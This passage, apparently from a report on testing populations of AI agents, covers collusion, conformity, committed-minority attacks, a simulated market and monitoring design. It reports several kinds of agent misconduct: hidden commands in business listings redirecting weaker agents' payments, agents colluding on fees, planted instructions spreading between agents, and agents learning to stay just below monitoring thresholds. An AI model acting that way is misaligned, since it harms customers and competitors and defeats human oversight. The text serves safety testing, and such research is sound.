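| Conflict | Agents with different goals fail to cooperate | False claims of urgency that push other firms' clients back |
| Collusion | Agents cooperate where they should compete | Fees above the competitive level |
| Spread of bad instructions | Agents pass on an instruction that none should follow | Agents that obey an instruction planted in one of them |
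| Collective capability | A group does what its members can't do separately | Tasks that only connected groups complete |

Collusion is the hardest to recognise because it can look much like useful cooperation. *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) cites work that treats the boundary between them as an open problem. Collusion is easier to recognise in a simulation because the institute sets the costs. If an appeal costs a firm $40 to prepare and competing agents all settle on a fee of $70, something has weakened competition. Reading the agents' messages would not be enough to rule out collusion because, as Tomašev and colleagues point out, pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high just by watching one another's prices.

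To test how bad instructions spread, the institute could plant a harmless one, such as an order to put a particular word in every appeal, and count how many other agents each obedient agent persuades to follow it. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) warns that a group can amplify a false belief even if none of its members would have spread misinformation on their own. A group of ten may be too small to reveal this amplification, because there are soon no new agents for the instruction to reach.

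Tomašev and colleagues propose looking for "collective capability signatures", which would show that a network of agents was approaching general intelligence. The main sign would be that the network routinely solves many kinds of tasks that no member can solve alone. They suggest tracking the hardest tasks that the best groups can complete and how often new collaborations produce new abilities. They would also map which agents communicate and look for stable clusters that exchange a lot of information.

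"No member can solve alone" needs a careful definition, because 1,000 copies that never communicate can succeed through repetition where one agent fails. A fair test therefore compares the population with 1,000 separate attempts, as step 5 does. Maps of communication can also mislead. The agents in the Hugging Face breach communicated heavily, but much of their work rested on a false belief about the grader. Tomašev and colleagues add that agents are hard to follow over time because they can be deleted, restarted or copied.

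### A thousand agents are not a thousand observations

Suppose 100 of 1,000 connected agents obey the planted instruction. If the agents were independent, the 95% margin of error on that 10% would be about two percentage points. But they read the same messages and copy one another, so their results are correlated. The formula for averaging estimates from correlated agents therefore applies here too. With a correlation of only 0.05, the effective sample size is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 20. The margin of error is then about 13 points, and the true rate could be close to zero or above 20%. Adding agents to the same group hardly helps, because the effective sample can never exceed 20 at this correlation. Dividing the agents into separate groups helps much more:

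| Use of 1,000 agents | Effective sample if the correlation is 0.05 |
|---|---|
| One group of 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 groups of 100 | 168 |
| 100 groups of 10 | 690 |
| 1,000 agents kept apart | 1,000 |

Small groups give more precise results for the same money, but they can't reveal behaviour that appears only in large ones. A sensible plan would use many small groups to estimate ordinary rates and save the large runs for effects that depend on group size.

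Some outcomes belong to the whole group, such as whether the office's queue collapses or all the firms settle on one fee. A run with 1,000 agents gives only one observation of such an outcome. If the queue doesn't collapse in five runs, the true chance of collapse could still be as high as 45% (the 95% upper bound). Forty runs without a collapse would lower the bound to 7%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%.

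These runs would be affordable with small models. Suppose the institute does 60 day-long runs at each population size with the agents connected, and another 60 with them apart. If 30 agents with moderately long histories share a chip that rents for $2 an hour, the programme would cost about $210,000. The same programme with frontier agents would cost about $24 million at the cost per agent-hour of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

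### Conventions and committed minorities

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes a controlled experiment on how groups settle on a convention. The experiment put 24 copies of a language model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, gaining 100 points if they matched and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent remembered its last five interactions and didn't know that it belonged to a group. Even so, groups running on three of the four models tested agreed on a single letter within about 15 rounds of 24 interactions each.

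Some letters won far more often than others, even with models that had no initial preference. In a version with only two letters, Q and M, an agent running on Llama 3.1 70B first chose M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. By its third interaction, it chose M 56.3% of the time. The agents reacted slightly differently to wins and losses with M than with Q, and each successful match reinforced the difference until the whole group used M. Testing an agent with an empty memory would not have revealed this.

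Flint Ashery and colleagues then added a committed minority, a few agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the whole group ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had already adopted. Similar experiments with people suggest a threshold of about 25%. A safety margin that worked for one model could therefore be useless for another.

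A follow-up study, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), tested the effect of size directly by simulating groups of up to about 10,000 agents choosing between two words. Running the model for every choice could have taken 20 million calls per simulation. But an agent that remembers five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories, so the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word with each memory, then used those probabilities to simulate the agents' choices. In checks, the results closely matched those from groups that ran the actual model.

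Groups became more predictable as they grew, but the size at which this happened varied widely. With one pair of words, Llama agents always agreed on the same word, even in groups of two. With another pair, a single agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to adopt the other. When Qwen agents chose between "Black" and "White", results varied until groups had about 10,000 members. Testing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would have caught the first two effects but missed the size at which the Qwen result became certain.

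The method also partly supports single-agent testing. Flint and colleagues could predict how groups would behave from one model's responses because they tested the model with every memory it could have in the game. Testing every possible memory is impossible for an agent that reads email and browses the web, so population tests become more valuable as agents' surroundings become more complicated.

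### Do groups recover from an attack?

An operator can repair the damage by removing the attackers if the group then returns to normal. Otherwise, a short attack can have a lasting effect. Two studies from 2026, mostly with small models, reached different conclusions about whether groups recover.

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, tested nine models with groups of 50 agents. In each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's opinions and chose between two positions, such as gun rights and gun control. Let m be the share of agents supporting the first position minus the share supporting the second. An agent's chance of choosing the first position closely followed:

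P(m) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

Here β measures how strongly the model follows the majority, and h measures the model's own bias. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. If β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, the group can stay in a state it would not have reached from an even split.

For example, if β is 2, a group can remain stuck as long as h is between −0.27 and 0.27. Suppose h is 0.1 in a group of 50 agents, so they lean slightly towards the first position. By the study's formula, about 15 agents that always support the second position would convert the rest. The others would stay converted after those 15 had left. If h were 0.3, the group would eventually return to the first position.

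In one test, De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 agents running on Gemma 3 27B. The group changed its opinion and kept the new one after the stubborn agents were gone. On a different topic, the group returned to its old opinion even after an attack by 225 stubborn agents. For Gemma, more than 60% of the 100 pairs of opinions fell in the range where a group could get stuck, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini.

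The study calls such a group "misaligned" only because it opposes the model's own leaning, and the topics included tea versus coffee. The prompt also gave the agents no facts or arguments, so they had little to go on except the rest of the group. The figures are therefore better evidence that conformity can trap a group than of how often groups will do something harmful.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) gave agents a more realistic job. Twelve agents running on Llama 3.1 8B decided whether to pass a security alert to a person or dismiss it. The prompt rewarded them for matching their partner, and each agent remembered five earlier interactions. Two of the alerts differed only in whether a minor record was missing or had arrived late. Agents working alone dismissed these two at similar rates, 39% and 34%. In groups, the gap reversed and grew to 28 percentage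 points.

Magistrali and Shani then tried to forecast the effect of attackers who always voted to dismiss. From the logs of groups without attackers, they calculated how often an agent dismissed the alert after seeing 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 dismissals in its memory. Attackers make higher counts more common. The forecast is the dismissal rate at which the honest agents' behaviour would produce the memories that keep it at that same rate. They recorded the forecasts before the attacks:

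| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate of honest agents | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

This is limited evidence of accuracy, since a constant guess of 65% would also have been within the study's five-point tolerance. But the forecasts were much closer than that guess, and predictions from the same logs were fairly good for groups of 24 and 48. A forecast from a single agent with artificial memories overestimated the normal dismissal rate by 18 points. Even a careful single-agent test can therefore be wrong when the task is less clear-cut than choosing a word.

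After six agents attacked for either 5 or 30 rounds, these groups returned on average to near their old dismissal rate. The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both studies' models, a group can get stuck only if a one-point rise in the share of peers choosing an action can raise each agent's probability of choosing it by more than one point. Magistrali and Shani estimated a maximum effect of 0.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, although the margin of error extended above one. De Marzo and colleagues also found no lasting reversal with Llama 3.1 8B on the one topic for which they show its results. An institute could measure this effect for any small model before anyone attacks it.

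Population tests can also show that a remedy has side effects. An attack by three agents raised the dismissal rate by 21 percentage points when honest agents couldn't read one another's reasons, but didn't raise it when they could. In a later test with a different alert and six attackers, however, sharing reasons made groups more likely to dismiss the alert even without an attack. They then reached a sustained 75% dismissal rate sooner than groups that shared random words.

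### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger and more realistic test, in which Microsoft researchers simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. Each customer agent had to find a restaurant or contractor that met a list of requirements, ask questions, compare offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus its price. If a suitable meal usually cost $20, they valued it at $40, so a customer who paid $18 for it gained $22. A customer who paid $18 for an unsuitable meal lost $18.

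The agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues conclude that replying first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as any advantage in quality, although for the least biased model the first offer was only about 4.5 times as likely to win as the third. More choice also made customers worse off. When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

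Small models were much easier to manipulate. Some businesses put false awards, invented reviews or hidden commands in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model at the time, resisted almost all of these attempts. Fake credentials worked on agents running on Qwen3-4B or GPT-OSS-20B, and hidden commands often redirected all of their payments. The older GPT-4o was vulnerable too. This is direct evidence that weaker agents can make a market less safe even when their operators mean no harm.

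A test of one shopping agent could have found the preference for early offers, but a test of a whole market can show how that preference affects competition. Bansal and colleagues expect it to make businesses compete on speed instead of quality. Their experiment could not confirm this, because the businesses' agents didn't learn from earlier sales. They also ran each experiment only five times. Five runs are enough to detect large differences between models but too few to find a rare market collapse.

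As in Johnson's study of scarce resources, more capable agents don't always produce better results for the group. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), four agents competed for a resource that could serve two of them. Groups of larger models overloaded it 72.5% of the time, and groups of smaller models 53.8%. If each agent had tossed a coin to decide whether to request the resource, they would have overloaded it only 31% of the time. Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap between larger and smaller models, according to the study.

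### How well would the results transfer?

Simulated users are more orderly than real ones. The customers in Microsoft's market wanted one to three items and never changed their minds, and each agent in the alert test had only two possible actions. Hammond and colleagues recommend studying how closely such tests match real deployments. An institute simulating the benefits office could first check whether its simulation reproduces the number and type of appeals from a past year, then use it to predict what agents would do.

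The choice of models is a bigger problem. Flint and colleagues used copies of a single model in each group, as did De Marzo and colleagues, but a real population would contain many models. Ten models make 45 possible pairs. Testing each pair in three proportions, at four sizes and with 60 runs would take 32,400 runs, and the results would go out of date when a popular new model appeared. Magistrali and Shani tried to extend their method to Qwen, Gemma and Phi, but these models gave such uniform answers to the alerts that the test revealed little about how their agents influence one another. Since an institute could not test every mixture, it could start with the most widely used models and add the ones that respond most strongly to their peers.

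It is also unclear who should do the testing. A developer can test a population of its own agents, but no single developer builds a population in which 5,000 firms use ten models. Each firm would have reason to leave the expense to someone else. A public institute could run open-weight models without permission, so it could test mixed groups of weak agents more easily than mixed groups of frontier agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making agents' owners carry insurance. This could add pressure to test, because insurers that had to pay for collective failures would want to know how likely those failures were.

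### Stress tests for institutions

Bank regulators face a similar difficulty, since no single bank is responsible for a financial crisis. They respond by testing whether each bank could survive one, which doesn't require predicting which bank or borrower would start it. In 2009, the US Federal Reserve and other regulators estimated how much 19 large banks would lose in a severe recession, and found that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion more capital.

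The same approach would test the institutions that deal with agents instead of the agents themselves. The benefits office could send itself 100,000 simulated appeals in a week, measure the backlog, and check how quickly staff could slow the intake without blocking urgent cases. It would not need to know which models the firms use or have access to them. The test would reveal a shortage of staff or a broken emergency procedure, but not a new way for agents to collude, because someone has to write the scenario first.

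Ordinary bank stress tests share the main weakness of single-agent tests because they examine one bank at a time, although a crisis often spreads when many firms sell the same assets at once. The Bank of England tried to correct this in an exercise that ended in 2024. It gave about 50 banks, insurers and funds the same market shock, asked each how it would react, and then had them respond again to the combined effect. The Bank found that some firms were counting on loans that the banks did not intend to make. A regulator could similarly ask the appeals firms what their agents would do if the office's queue doubled, and might find that they all planned to file early.

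### Monitoring after release

Monitoring covers the real mixture of models, users and institutions, which no laboratory can fully copy. Goemans and colleagues recommend it partly because developers can't foresee everything people will build with their models. But monitoring usually has no comparison group. If the office's backlog grows after firms start using agents, the cause might be the agents or a change in the benefit rules. The office could create a comparison by accepting appeals filed by agents in half of its regions first, as long as claimants elsewhere could still appeal in the usual way.

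Agents or their operators may also adapt to what the monitors measure. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn to stay just below fixed thresholds, so they would hide the details of monitoring and change the measures over time. They would also track trends, because a group's abilities may grow gradually.

The alert experiment suggests a way to combine monitoring with stress tests. Its forecasts came from logs of normal operation, so a company could use its existing records to estimate how its agents would respond to an attack, without exposing real customers to one. Those records would need to include what each agent had read before it acted. A single company could record that for its own 20 agents, but the records for the whole population would be spread across 5,000 companies.
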